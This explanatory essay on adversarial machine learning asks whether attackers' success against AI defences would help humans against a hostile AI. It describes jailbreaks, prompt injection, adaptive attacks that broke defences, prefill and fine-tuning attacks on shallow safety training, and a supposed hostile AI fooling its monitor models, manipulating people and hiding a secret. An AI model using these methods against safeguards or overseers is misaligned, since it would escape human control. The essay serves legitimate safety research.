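# Does the Attacker's Advantage in Adversarial Machine Learning Favour Humans Against a Hostile AI?

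## What adversarial attacks are and what the question asks

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems (programs that learn their behaviour from data) and defences against them. The modern field dates from 2013, when two groups, one including Battista Biggio and the other Christian Szegedy, showed that a computer search could find small changes to an input that made a neural network give a wrong answer. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who has broken many of the proposed defences, says in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that researchers then made very little progress in ten years and more than nine thousand papers.

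A hostile AI is an AI system that acts against human interests and resists attempts to stop it. People usually expect that a sufficiently intelligent one would beat us. *AI can win a conflict against us* argues this by analogy with chess, where anyone playing Magnus Carlsen can predict that he will find better moves than they do, even though they can't predict his exact moves. The record of adversarial attacks seems to point in the other direction, since people have kept finding inputs that defeat otherwise very capable systems. The question is whether humans fighting a hostile AI would have the same attacker's advantage.

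### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system make a mistake. In Carlini's illustration, an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After someone alters the photograph in a way that people can barely see, the classifier labels it guacamole with 99% confidence.

Early papers used the term only for tiny edits like this one. Goodfellow, who coined it, now prefers a wider meaning (*Defense Against the Dark Arts*, 2018). He counts his own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material", because he had deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model. Under his definition, mistakes are measured against correct behaviour, regardless of what a human viewer sees. An adversarial example can also fail to fool the model, so it makes sense to speak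 of an error rate on adversarial examples. For attacks on language models, the usual figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of targeted behaviours, on which an attack succeeds.

Finding such an input is an optimisation problem, and a close relative of training. A model has parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the model's output is on input x when the right answer is y. Training changes θ to bring the loss down. The attacker leaves θ alone and changes x to push the loss up:

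$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here δ is the change to the input and S is the set of changes that the rules allow, such as those that change no pixel by more than a fixed amount. Gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps in the direction that alters the loss fastest, can be used both to train the model and to attack it. This is why Carlini says, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." Ordinary software has no equivalent, since nobody can find the bugs in a compiled C++ program by running gradient descent on it.

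The defender's problem wraps around the attacker's. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

In this formula, the inner maximum is the worst loss that any allowed change can cause on an example drawn from the data distribution 𝒟. The outer minimum is the smallest average of those worst losses that any choice of parameters can achieve. Adversarial training puts the formula into practice by training a model on attacks made against it, so that it learns to resist them. If the outer minimum is near zero, almost no allowed change fools the model.

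The guarantee covers only S. It also depends on the true inner maximum, which the trainer never has. The trainer has only the worst input that some attack algorithm managed to find. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around individual images and kept reaching similar losses. From this they conjectured that other attacks using the same gradient information would do little better. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy under attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour pictures.

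Certified robustness relies on a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit changes the model's output, rather than on tests against the best attack found so far. The limits tend to be small. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, cites a leading method called DensePure, which reached 77.8% certified accuracy on a standard photograph benchmark. Its certified accuracy dropped to 54.6% when the limit was tripled, even though changes of that size are still invisible to people.

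### Worst case and average case

A toy classifier gives some sense of why changes this small can do so much damage. It multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "cat" if the total is above zero. Each weight is either 0.01 or -0.01. The attacker may change each pixel by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about five of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

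An attacker who wants the score down lowers every pixel with a positive weight and raises every pixel with a negative one. Each pixel contributes a trivial 0.0002, but all the contributions point the same way:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.02 = 2.0$$

Now let a coin flip decide the direction for each pixel. The contributions are the same size as before but mostly cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of pixels:

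$$\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.02$$

The worst-case attack changes the score a hundred times as much as typical random noise does, although it changes no pixel by a larger amount. A logistic classifier converts scores to probabilities, so it classifies a picture with a score of 1 as a cat with 73% confidence. The attack lowers the score to −1 and the confidence to 27%, while random noise leaves the confidence at about 73%. The gap widens with the size of the input, and for a million pixels the attack's effect on the score would be a thousand times that of random noise.

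The first half of this arithmetic comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which also showed the effect in real models. A logistic classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% of the attacked digits wrong, though the limit on changes to each pixel was much looser, at a quarter of the pixel range. A network with no special training misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training on randomly perturbed images as a defence made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, while adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

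The toy example is a limited guide to deep networks, because they are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks along the path from an ordinary image to its attacked version and found more non-linearity there than in random directions. The example illustrates how small changes can add up, but researchers still disagree about what makes large networks vulnerable.

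The distinction between average-case performance and adversarial robustness still holds. Average-case performance is how well a system does on typical inputs. Adversarial robustness is how well it does on the worst inputs an attacker can find, and a superb average is little evidence of it. Go programs that surpass top professionals in the common case can do worse than an amateur in certain situations, according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Carlini adds that if a determined adversary cannot cause a failure, bad luck will not cause it either. But a system could run well for years with a flaw that an adversary can exploit, because ordinary use may never trigger it.

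### What the attacker knows and may do

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows, may do and is trying to achieve. Goodfellow treats it as the rules of a game, and the attacker's goal matters as much as the permitted moves. A prankster who wants a face-recognition lock to misidentify people has an easy task compared with a burglar, who needs the lock to recognise him as one particular employee with access to the building.

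An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, as anyone does who downloads an openly released model. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, as with a commercial chatbot. Goodfellow complains that papers use "black box" loosely. It matters, for example, whether the attacker sees probabilities or only a final label, and whether the attacker can send any trial inputs at all.

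Attackers can work around a lack of access to a model because an attack built on one model can also work against another, which is called transfer. cleverhans' *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (2017) describes how an attacker who cannot see inside a defended model can train a substitute to imitate its answers, then attack the substitute. Goodfellow reproduces an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which images built to fool four classifiers at once reduced the accuracy of a fifth, which was not used to build them, to between 0 and 6%.

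An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it must beat. Some defences, for instance, deprive the attacker of a useful gradient without removing any of the model's errors. They resist standard attacks but fail against an attacker who knows how they work and uses a substitute model instead. The order of moves also matters. The designers of text CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites once used to keep out bots, were trying to fool neural networks but had to move first. Their opponents trained networks on the puzzles and had beaten them by 2013. Goodfellow calls the defender's task extremely difficult when the defender has to commit first and the attacker can react, and he gives this as the main reason the problem remains unsolved. On this account, a good part of the attacker's advantage comes from moving last.

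Language models brought new kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its developers trained it to refuse. In one well-known case, the user asks for a napalm recipe as a bedtime story that a mother used to read. A universal jailbreak works across many requests. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, so that the agent follows them. An example is a line in a web page telling an assistant to forward its user's email. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with adaptive attacks, which got past them.

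Success is harder to define for attacks on language models than for attacks on image classifiers, where the right label is known. No formula can determine whether a model has given usable bomb-making instructions. Carlini thinks he can tell within two days whether an image defence works, but he doubts that anyone can do the same for a language model.

All of these attacks exploit weaknesses that training creates by accident. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately plants in a model and that a secret trigger activates.

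### The inference and its premises

The hopeful argument for humans needs four premises:

1. Attackers have usually won against machine-learning systems.
2. A hostile AI would be a machine-learning system, with weaknesses of the same sort.
3. Humans would be the attackers.
4. A successful attack would matter to the outcome of the conflict.

If all four hold, humans would have an advantage over a hostile AI, even one far more capable than they are, but each of the four has its own critics.

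Few people dispute that attackers have a long record of beating defences. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, from FAR.AI, reports no known case of a machine-learning system that solves a non-trivial problem withstanding a well-resourced attack. The disagreement is over what this record shows. If most of the defeated defences were thin patches on weak models, the record is mainly evidence about those patches. Much of it also comes from experiments with slightly altered images, which Goodfellow himself regards as a toy research problem with little bearing on practical security. But this does not obviously help defenders, since real attackers have more freedom than those experiments allow.

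Whether a hostile AI would share these weaknesses may depend on how capable it is. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* concedes that most known adversarial examples look like incompetence. A merely incompetent system is unlikely to endanger humanity, so any AI good enough to be dangerous may have outgrown these weaknesses or be able to repair itself. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, proposes instead that even a superintelligent system could keep stable blind spots that are harmless in normal operation but lead to obviously bad decisions when an adversary sets up the right situation. He argues from the paradoxes of decision theory, so this is only a hypothesis about such systems.

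The FAR.AI essay gives subjective odds of 20% that adversarial robustness will be solved before transformative AI (roughly, AI on which a large part of the world economy depends), 45% that it will be solved afterwards, and 35% that it will never be solved. Measuring how the attack success rate changes as the capability gap varies would provide better evidence. This gap is the difference in general ability between attacker and target, which researchers usually measure by benchmark scores.

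Human attackers have normally had the model's weights or unlimited attempts, and time to adapt to a fixed defence. A hostile AI might allow none of this, and it might also be the attacker. The main worry in the FAR.AI essay is that a misaligned system would exploit the helper models that people use to train and inspect it, which are also machine-learning systems and just as easy to fool. People can be manipulated too, and the essay cites cult members who gave up their possessions, their liberty and sometimes their lives.

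To help humans against a hostile AI, an attack has to cause a useful error at the right time, such as making the AI shut down or reveal its plans. Getting a classifier to label a cat as guacamole is not enough. An AI can also be exploitable without being beaten. The FAR.AI essay would count an AI as robust even if opponents could permanently trick it into giving them 10% more in a trade, and a hostile AI could lose value in this way and still win. One proposal for turning an exploit into a defeat is to plant a backdoor in advance, because the people who plant it choose what the trigger does.

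These disputes lead to three positions. The first is that the record favours humans, because attackers have kept beating machine-learning systems and a hostile AI would be another such system. The second is that the record will not apply to a far stronger system, because it reflects shallow defences and limited models, and the stronger system would not have these weaknesses. The third is that the advantage belongs to whichever side attacks, which may well be the AI.

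## The case that the attack record favours humans

The best evidence for the first position is five studies, published between 2017 and 2025, in which researchers tried to break other people's defences. They got past 50 of the 52 they tested, though at least two defences appear in both of the studies on language models, so the number of separate defences is slightly lower. The defences range from detectors for doctored images to safeguards on AI agents that handle email.

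### Defences for image classifiers

By 2017 researchers had mostly failed to make neural networks label adversarial examples correctly. Several groups had turned to detecting and rejecting these images instead, which looked easier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers published on the idea, so they weren't selecting weak ones. Three detectors used a second neural network to separate natural images from attacked ones. The others looked for statistical oddities in the image or in the network's internal values, or blurred and randomised the input.

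Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against three kinds of attacker. One did not know the detector was there, one knew everything about it, and one knew what type of detector it was but had not seen its parameters. A detector by Grosse and colleagues caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it, but when the attacker knew about it, every attack succeeded, and the changes to the images had to be only about 10% larger. Of the ten detectors, five added no robustness against the fully informed attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

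A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, all from one leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they made the gradient missing, random or numerically useless without fixing the model's errors. The researchers replaced whatever blocked the gradient with a smooth approximation, or averaged over the randomness, and beat six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

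Some defences were much weaker than their designers had claimed. One randomly resized and padded each picture before classifying it. Its designers' strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%, and they dismissed a stronger one as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found a practical way to attack the whole range of random changes at once, and accuracy fell to zero. Another defence, called thermometer encoding, rewrote each pixel's brightness as a string of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. A stronger attack reduced that to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves alone, because the designers had trained the combined model against a weak attack.

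Defences kept failing even after testing improved, which makes poor testing a weaker explanation for their record. In 2017 hardly any published defence had been tested against an adaptive attack, and in 2018 only about a third had, but by 2020 nearly all had. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether this better testing had produced better defences. They chose thirteen from three leading conferences and beat every one. For most of them, the attack reduced the defended model's accuracy to that of a baseline model, so the defence added no protection.

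The attackers didn't need any new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had run on their own work. The designers often made the mistake of reusing an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without rethinking it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues contacted all the designers. One group never replied, and the others accepted that the attacks worked.

### Defences for language models

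Two studies that tested many language-model defences got much the same result as the image studies, although there was some reason to hope that text would be easier to defend. In the question session after *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini granted that a prompt gives an attacker far fewer possibilities than an image with a million continuously adjustable values. Attack algorithms also work less well on text, because an attacker can't change a word slightly, as they can a pixel.

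Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, attacked eight defences against prompt injection. Each of their 100 test cases contained an instruction, hidden in text such as an email or a review, for an agent to make a payment, leak private data or do some other harm. An undefended agent built on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, obeyed 56% of the ready-made injections. One defence, extra training on failed attacks, cut that to 12%. Adaptive attacks then succeeded more than half the time against every defence.

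A second agent, built on Llama3-8B, looked much safer because it followed only 9% of the ready-made injections with no defence. Adaptive attacks raised that to more than 50%, even with defences in place. Both models are small and old, and the attackers could see their weights, so the study is weak evidence about the best current systems. It does show that an agent can resist most ready-made attacks and still be vulnerable to adaptive ones.

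*The Attacker Moves Second*, which appeared in October 2025 and then at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, was a larger effort by fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. They complained that designers were testing their defences on fixed lists of old attacks, or on general-purpose attack algorithms that nobody had adapted to the defence. They thought work on language models was worse in this respect than work on image classifiers had been ten years earlier.

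They ran their own attacks as a loop that proposes an input, scores how close it came to working, keeps the most promising attempts and revises them. This loop can use gradients or reinforcement learning, in which an attacking language model trains on its own successes. The team also used an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and human red-teamers, who try to break a system to test it. They used the attacks they expected to work best against each of twelve defences, and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They tested whether each defence could be broken and did not try to measure how much effort it took.

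The twelve defences work in four ways. Prompting defences add instructions, for example by marking which text to trust or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Training defences teach the model to resist known attacks. Filters are separate models that screen the main model's inputs or outputs. Secret checks rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know, such as a code word that the model should still be able to repeat after reading suspect text.

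| Kind of defence | Name | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | over 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | over 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | over 90% |
| Filter | Model Armor | over 90% |
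| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| Secret check | MELON | 95% |

The rates show how misleading the earlier tests were. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a standard list, and MetaSecAlign had a reported rate of 2%. The new rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Many of the injections that got past the filters read like ordinary office notices, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate text. The team still thought filters worth having, because they stop unsophisticated attackers with little overhead.

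In the human part of the study, more than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. Each of its 40 challenges asked them to make an AI agent carry out a hidden instruction, and the contestants beat all 40. They found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting alone. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people collectively succeeded every time. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, since it sets one program against hundreds of contestants combined. Still, the result is the opposite of that for image classifiers, where algorithms that needed little computation broke defences far more effectively than any person could. If people are the better attackers against systems that use language, that supports the first position, although *The Attacker Moves Second* presents the finding only as a description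 of the present.

Researchers haven't stopped proposing defences. *AgentSentry* (2026) presents another one against prompt injection, which came too late for either study to attack.

### Why it helps to move second

The usual explanation for these results is an asymmetry in what each side has to do. As Athalye and colleagues put it, an attacker needs to demonstrate only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. The same paper recommends a way of scoring defences that makes the asymmetry concrete. Let f(a(x)) be 1 if the model still gets image x right after attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. A designer might try several attacks and report the accuracy under the most damaging one:

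$$\min_{a} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[ f(a(x)) \right]$$

The attacker, however, can choose a different attack for each image, so the accuracy that matters is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[ \min_{a} f(a(x)) \right]$$

Suppose two attacks each fool the model on half the images, but on opposite halves. The first formula gives 50% accuracy. The second gives zero, because every image falls to one attack or the other. Later attacks can only lower the second formula's result or leave it unchanged. A defence that stays the same therefore never gets safer after publication, and may well get weaker.

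Repeated attempts help the attacker too. If a defence blocks 99% of attempts and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 tries and over 99% in 500. Real attempts aren't independent, so an attacker who learns from failures should do better than this, and one who repeats the same idea would do worse.

Knowing the defence also helps the attacker, but how much it helps varies widely. Grosse's detector caught nearly everything until the attacker knew about it, and then it stopped nothing. The difference was much smaller for MELON, one of the secret checks. The automated search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how MELON worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge. So a defender who keeps everything secret may gain a lot or very little, and it's hard to know which in advance.

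### Carlini's lessons from the field

Carlini co-wrote four of the five studies. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he drew on that experience to present his field as a warning to AI alignment researchers, who want to ensure AI systems do what people intend.

His main example is a defence published at one of the top computer security conferences. The defended classifier got 92% of ordinary images right. When Carlini ran the designers' own test attack on a sample of images, accuracy rose to 100%, although an attack is supposed to lower it. The designers had an explanation for this. Carlini reversed the direction of the attack by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%. The conference's reviewers had accepted the paper, even though it was in the part of the field that researchers understand best.

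People tell Carlini that he can always find an easy paper to attack and should judge the field by its best work. He responds by citing the best accuracy under attack anyone has achieved on CIFAR10, a set of small colour pictures. In 2020 that figure seemed to be rising in a straight line towards around 90% by the time of his talk, but it levelled off. Carlini allows that the problem may have been too hard, since it gives the attacker complete access to the model and lets them alter any pixel. But he finds it worrying that machines still can't reliably do what any five-year-old can.

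He therefore advises alignment researchers to avoid any problem that contains the adversarial-example problem, because he says they are "going to lose" if they take one on.

### From beaten defences to a hostile AI

Carlini meant this as bad news for people who have to defend AI systems. On the first position, it also implies that humans have the advantage against a hostile AI. If the defender of a machine-learning system loses, a hostile AI should lose too, because it would have to defend itself.

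In March 2023 a reader on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, argued in a comment on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that adversarial examples are "a weapon against the AIs we can use for good" and that solving adversarial robustness would let the AIs harden themselves. On this view, it is partly lucky that thousands of papers have failed to solve the problem. The reader wrote briefly and informally, and admitted to not having read the essay yet, but the comment's examples are worth taking seriously.

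The better example is an AI with a secret, which it may find hard to keep if it has to go on dealing with people who are deliberately trying to get it out. The commenter imagines jailbreaking a system until it reveals that it has already hacked a server that people use to log in remotely. This is close to what jailbreaks already do, and investigators wouldn't have to take a hostile AI's word for it, because they could check the server. They could be wrong many times and still learn what they need from one true confession. But today's models have only been trained to refuse certain requests. A system that is hiding something for its own purposes might guard it much more carefully, and the attack record contains little evidence about that.

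The other example is fighting robot armies with adversarial examples, which the commenter calls one of the "clownier versions" of the idea and finds implausible at first sight, but the commenter does think active militaries should already be looking at camouflage that fools several vision systems at once, since people use such systems for targeting. Transfer between models gives this some support, as do real-world demonstrations, such as the 3D-printed object mentioned in Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Fooling a classifier in a demonstration still falls far short of stopping an army, whose machines might carry several kinds of sensor and fire anyway.

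A stronger version of the comment's argument is that a hostile AI would need information to act in the world, and people would control much of it. The AI would have to handle all of it safely, including emails, web pages and camera images designed to mislead it. If it cut itself off from this material, it would be safer from attack but would know less and have less influence. If it ran as many identical copies, an attack that worked on one might well work on the rest. To fix its weaknesses, it would have to solve a problem that skilled researchers have worked on for more than a decade without solving.

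The 50 beaten defences were of many kinds, including detectors for altered images, randomised inputs, retrained models, carefully written instructions, filters and secret code words. They were used on tasks as different as reading digits and managing a calendar. If all 50 had been detectors for altered images, the natural conclusion would be that detecting altered images is hard. Given the variety, it seems more likely that the defences share some underlying weakness than that each designer made an unrelated blunder. A hostile AI built with similar methods could easily have the same weakness.

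The commenter did not push the argument this far and had several reservations. A lack of robustness doesn't make an AI's aims any better, so the commenter didn't expect "particularly strong alignment properties" from it. The commenter also thought that the most important uses for such attacks would come after AIs could retrain themselves without human consent, which is also when they could start repairing their weaknesses. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI replied that the period in which AIs were dangerous but still easy to exploit might be quite short. Ideally, the commenter would make AIs robust to most attacks but leave a few secret weaknesses. If that isn't possible, the commenter guessed that it would be better overall to solve adversarial robustness, even though humans would lose the weapon.

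### How much weight the record can bear

On the whole, the attackers seem to have been careful not to pick easy targets or leave out their failures, either of which would make a count of 50 out of 52 mean little. Carlini and Wagner used the earliest papers on detection, and Athalye and colleagues took a whole class of defences from one conference. Tramèr and colleagues chose only peer-reviewed defences that each illustrated a distinct idea, and they reported on every defence they had initially selected. *The Attacker Moves Second* chose its defences to cover a wide range of techniques, which leaves more room for judgement.

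A bigger concern is that the published attacks and defences may not be representative. Nearly all 52 defences came from research papers, whose designers had good reason to present something new and little to lose if it failed. Google's Model Armor, a commercial product, is an exception. Companies and armies may have better defences that they don't describe in public. Failed attacks are also less interesting to publish, so defences that hold up probably get less attention than they should. Schneier on Security compares the field to code-breaking research in the 1990s, when so little was known that newcomers had plenty of opportunities to publish. One would expect a young field like that to have a long list of broken defences, whether or not good ones are possible.

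According to the same article, mathematical attacks make good academic papers, but insecure software is the more likely way into most machine-learning systems. If that also holds for a hostile AI, people fighting it might do better to attack the ordinary computers and networks it runs on, and the record of adversarial examples would matter less than it seems to.

The failures aren't independent. Seven of the nine defences from 2018 relied on the same trick, and Tramèr and colleagues found, after choosing their thirteen, that some could fail in similar ways. So 50 broken defences amount to far fewer than 50 separate pieces of evidence. The attackers overlap as well, since Carlini worked on four of the studies. The image results may show what a small group of exceptional specialists can do, which would be less comforting if humanity had to rely on that group in an emergency. The red-teaming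 competition is somewhat reassuring because it shows that a large crowd can succeed too, at least against language models.

The attack record partly reflects overclaiming by designers who tested their defences poorly. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the techniques for a proper test already existed but that designers were using them badly. If a designer reports 80% robustness after a weak test and the real figure turns out to be 30%, the gap reflects the test more than any limit on how robust a model could be. Tramèr and colleagues say explicitly that they don't consider the defences worthless and that some versions may improve robustness. A hostile AI would presumably test itself harder than an academic working to a deadline, because it would have more at stake.

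Some defences partly held up. The two survivors of 2018 both used forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack for the version by Mądry and colleagues, about what its designers had claimed, and could not push the other below the more modest robustness claimed for it. Seven years later, *The Attacker Moves Second* says that adversarial training provides meaningful robustness when the training process keeps searching for new attacks, though only against the kind of attack it searches for. The 2018 count also leaves out two defences with mathematical proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. Including those three, attackers broke seven of twelve defences at that conference.

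A model that is right 47% of the time under attack isn't much help to a defender who needs to be right every time. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* also notes that the best defences largely stop changes too small to see, but visible changes that wouldn't confuse a person still beat them easily.

A defender may not need to be right every time, though. The essay describes a hypothetical self-driving car that gets a reward of 1 for reaching its destination, 3 for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs, and −10 for crashing. Someone with these stickers can delay the passengers, but the car still avoids crashing. A hostile AI might be like this, with many weaknesses that slow it down but none that would make it lose the conflict. In the image studies, the attacker succeeds by producing a wrong label, sometimes one chosen in advance, but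 no label does more harm than another, so the studies can't be used to tell harmless mistakes from fatal ones.

In the studies of AI agents, the attacker has to make the agent take a particular action, such as sending money or passing on private data, which is much closer to what people would need to do to a hostile AI. Attackers still succeeded more than half the time against every defence that Zhan and colleagues tested, and more than 90% of the time against most of those in *The Attacker Moves Second*. These results are probably the strongest part of the case. But the agents were ordinary assistants running on models from 2025 or earlier, and none was trying to resist its attackers for reasons of its own. Evidence on whether stronger systems are harder to beat has to come from elsewhere, such as the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak tests and the attack on superhuman Go programs.

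## The case that the record reflects shallow defences

Someone can accept that attackers have nearly always won and still doubt that humans would beat a hostile AI. They could argue that the attackers faced poor systems with thin defences, and that a much stronger AI would have neither weakness. Several arguments support this view, some much better than others.

### Systems that only imitate understanding

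The simplest argument is that attackers can fool machine-learning systems because the systems are not very intelligent. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, an essay from FAR.AI, describes a version in which today's systems offer only a "facsimile of intelligence". Even KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person, struggles with positions that call for careful counting. Given such flaws, it is perhaps more surprising that these systems do so well than that people can fool them. On this view, a system that properly understood its situation would notice that an email was bait, much as a wary person would. The essay calls this argument plausible. It also notes that pre-training (a first round of training on a large body of general data) makes image classifiers harder to attack, which is some evidence that ability helps.

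If AI systems are vulnerable because they lack intelligence, AI that could transform the economy is probably decades away, and most of the weaknesses will be gone by the time it arrives. People who expect such AI within ten years can't rely on this argument so easily, because they would need the problem to disappear in one decade after very little progress in the last.

The comparison with a wary person is also less secure than it looks, because people may have undiscovered adversarial examples. Experiments on people are expensive, and researchers cannot inspect a brain the way they inspect a network. An attacker who could copy someone's brain and calculate which change to a sentence would affect it most might often succeed. Human robustness may therefore partly reflect attackers' poor access to the brain, and an AI whose weights had leaked would not have that protection.

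Greater ability has not automatically brought robustness either. Making an image classifier more robust usually makes it less accurate on ordinary images, which the essay calls a "robustness tax". In 2022 DensePure classified 84% of ordinary photographs correctly, a level that undefended classifiers had reached four years earlier. Another method, DiffPure, classified 74% correctly on ordinary photographs and 43% under attack. The most capable system of its day may therefore be one of the easier ones to attack, unless its builders can spare some ability and are willing to give it up.

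### Safety training a few tokens deep

There is direct evidence that safety training, one kind of defence for language models, is shallow. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how a model chooses the first few tokens of its answer.

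Refusals tend to begin the same way. On a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained version of Llama-2-7B, a small open model, began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Base models, which have had no safety training, usually complied. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, and a second base model, Gemma-7B, to 85.4%. When researchers started the answer for them with "I apologize, but I cannot", those rates dropped to 2.1% and 1.0%. Base models have already learned that text that opens with a refusal usually goes on refusing. Safety training can therefore work by teaching the model to open with a refusal and changing almost nothing else.

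To find out whether training does take the shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained and base models at each position in a harmful answer. They used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

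Here π(v | x, y_{<k}) is the probability that a model picks token v after the request x and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer y. The sum is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. It was far higher over the first few tokens than later, so the safety-trained model behaved much like the base model deep in a harmful answer.

An extreme case makes the danger clear. The probability of a harmful answer h is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest:

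$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

If training reduces the first factor to zero and leaves the second at 1, the model never gives the harmful answer in ordinary tests, but anyone who can get it past the first token gets the whole answer.

The usual training methods do little to prevent this. People who write example answers don't write ones that start helping with a crime and then stop. When a model trains on its own answers, nearly all of them open with a refusal and so contain nothing to correct later on.

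Qi and colleagues tested whether deeper training would help. They trained the safety-trained Llama model on 256 extra examples in which a harmful answer breaks off after up to 100 tokens and turns into a refusal. They then compared the retrained model with the original on three kinds of attack. One supplies the opening of a harmful answer. Another adds a string of characters that a search algorithm has chosen to make the model begin by agreeing. The last tries many settings for how randomly the model picks its tokens.

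| Attack | Success on original model | Success after deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string, first benchmark | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised string, second benchmark | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied settings, first benchmark | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied settings, second benchmark | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model lost very little general usefulness. Such large gains from a small change are what one would expect if the old defence failed because it was shallow. Still, the optimised string worked almost one time in five. That attack aims for an agreeable opening, which helps much less against a model with the deeper training, so an attacker who adapted to the new defence would probably do better.

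Further training can also remove the refusals quickly. Qi and colleagues trained the original Llama model on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. The changes were again largest in the first few tokens. When the researchers penalised changes to the first five tokens, the rate after a complete run of this attack was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

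These models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, but researchers were still working on the same problem in 2026. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a theorem explaining why common training methods change mainly the early tokens. Language models tend to continue as they began, so training has little to correct at later positions. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that suppresses harmful text about three times as strongly as standard training, with much of the improvement deep in the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the safety decision early but makes the model write out an assessment and a decision before it answers. After that decision, the trained and untrained models become similar again, so an attacker who could corrupt the decision might still get everything that follows.

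In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through answers and examined the model's internal values at that point. A simple statistical test on those values could tell harmful answers from harmless ones, and the distinction became clearer as the answer got longer. The model already contained the information that the answer was harmful, so ignorance can't be the whole reason models keep writing such answers.

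### Refusals and competence

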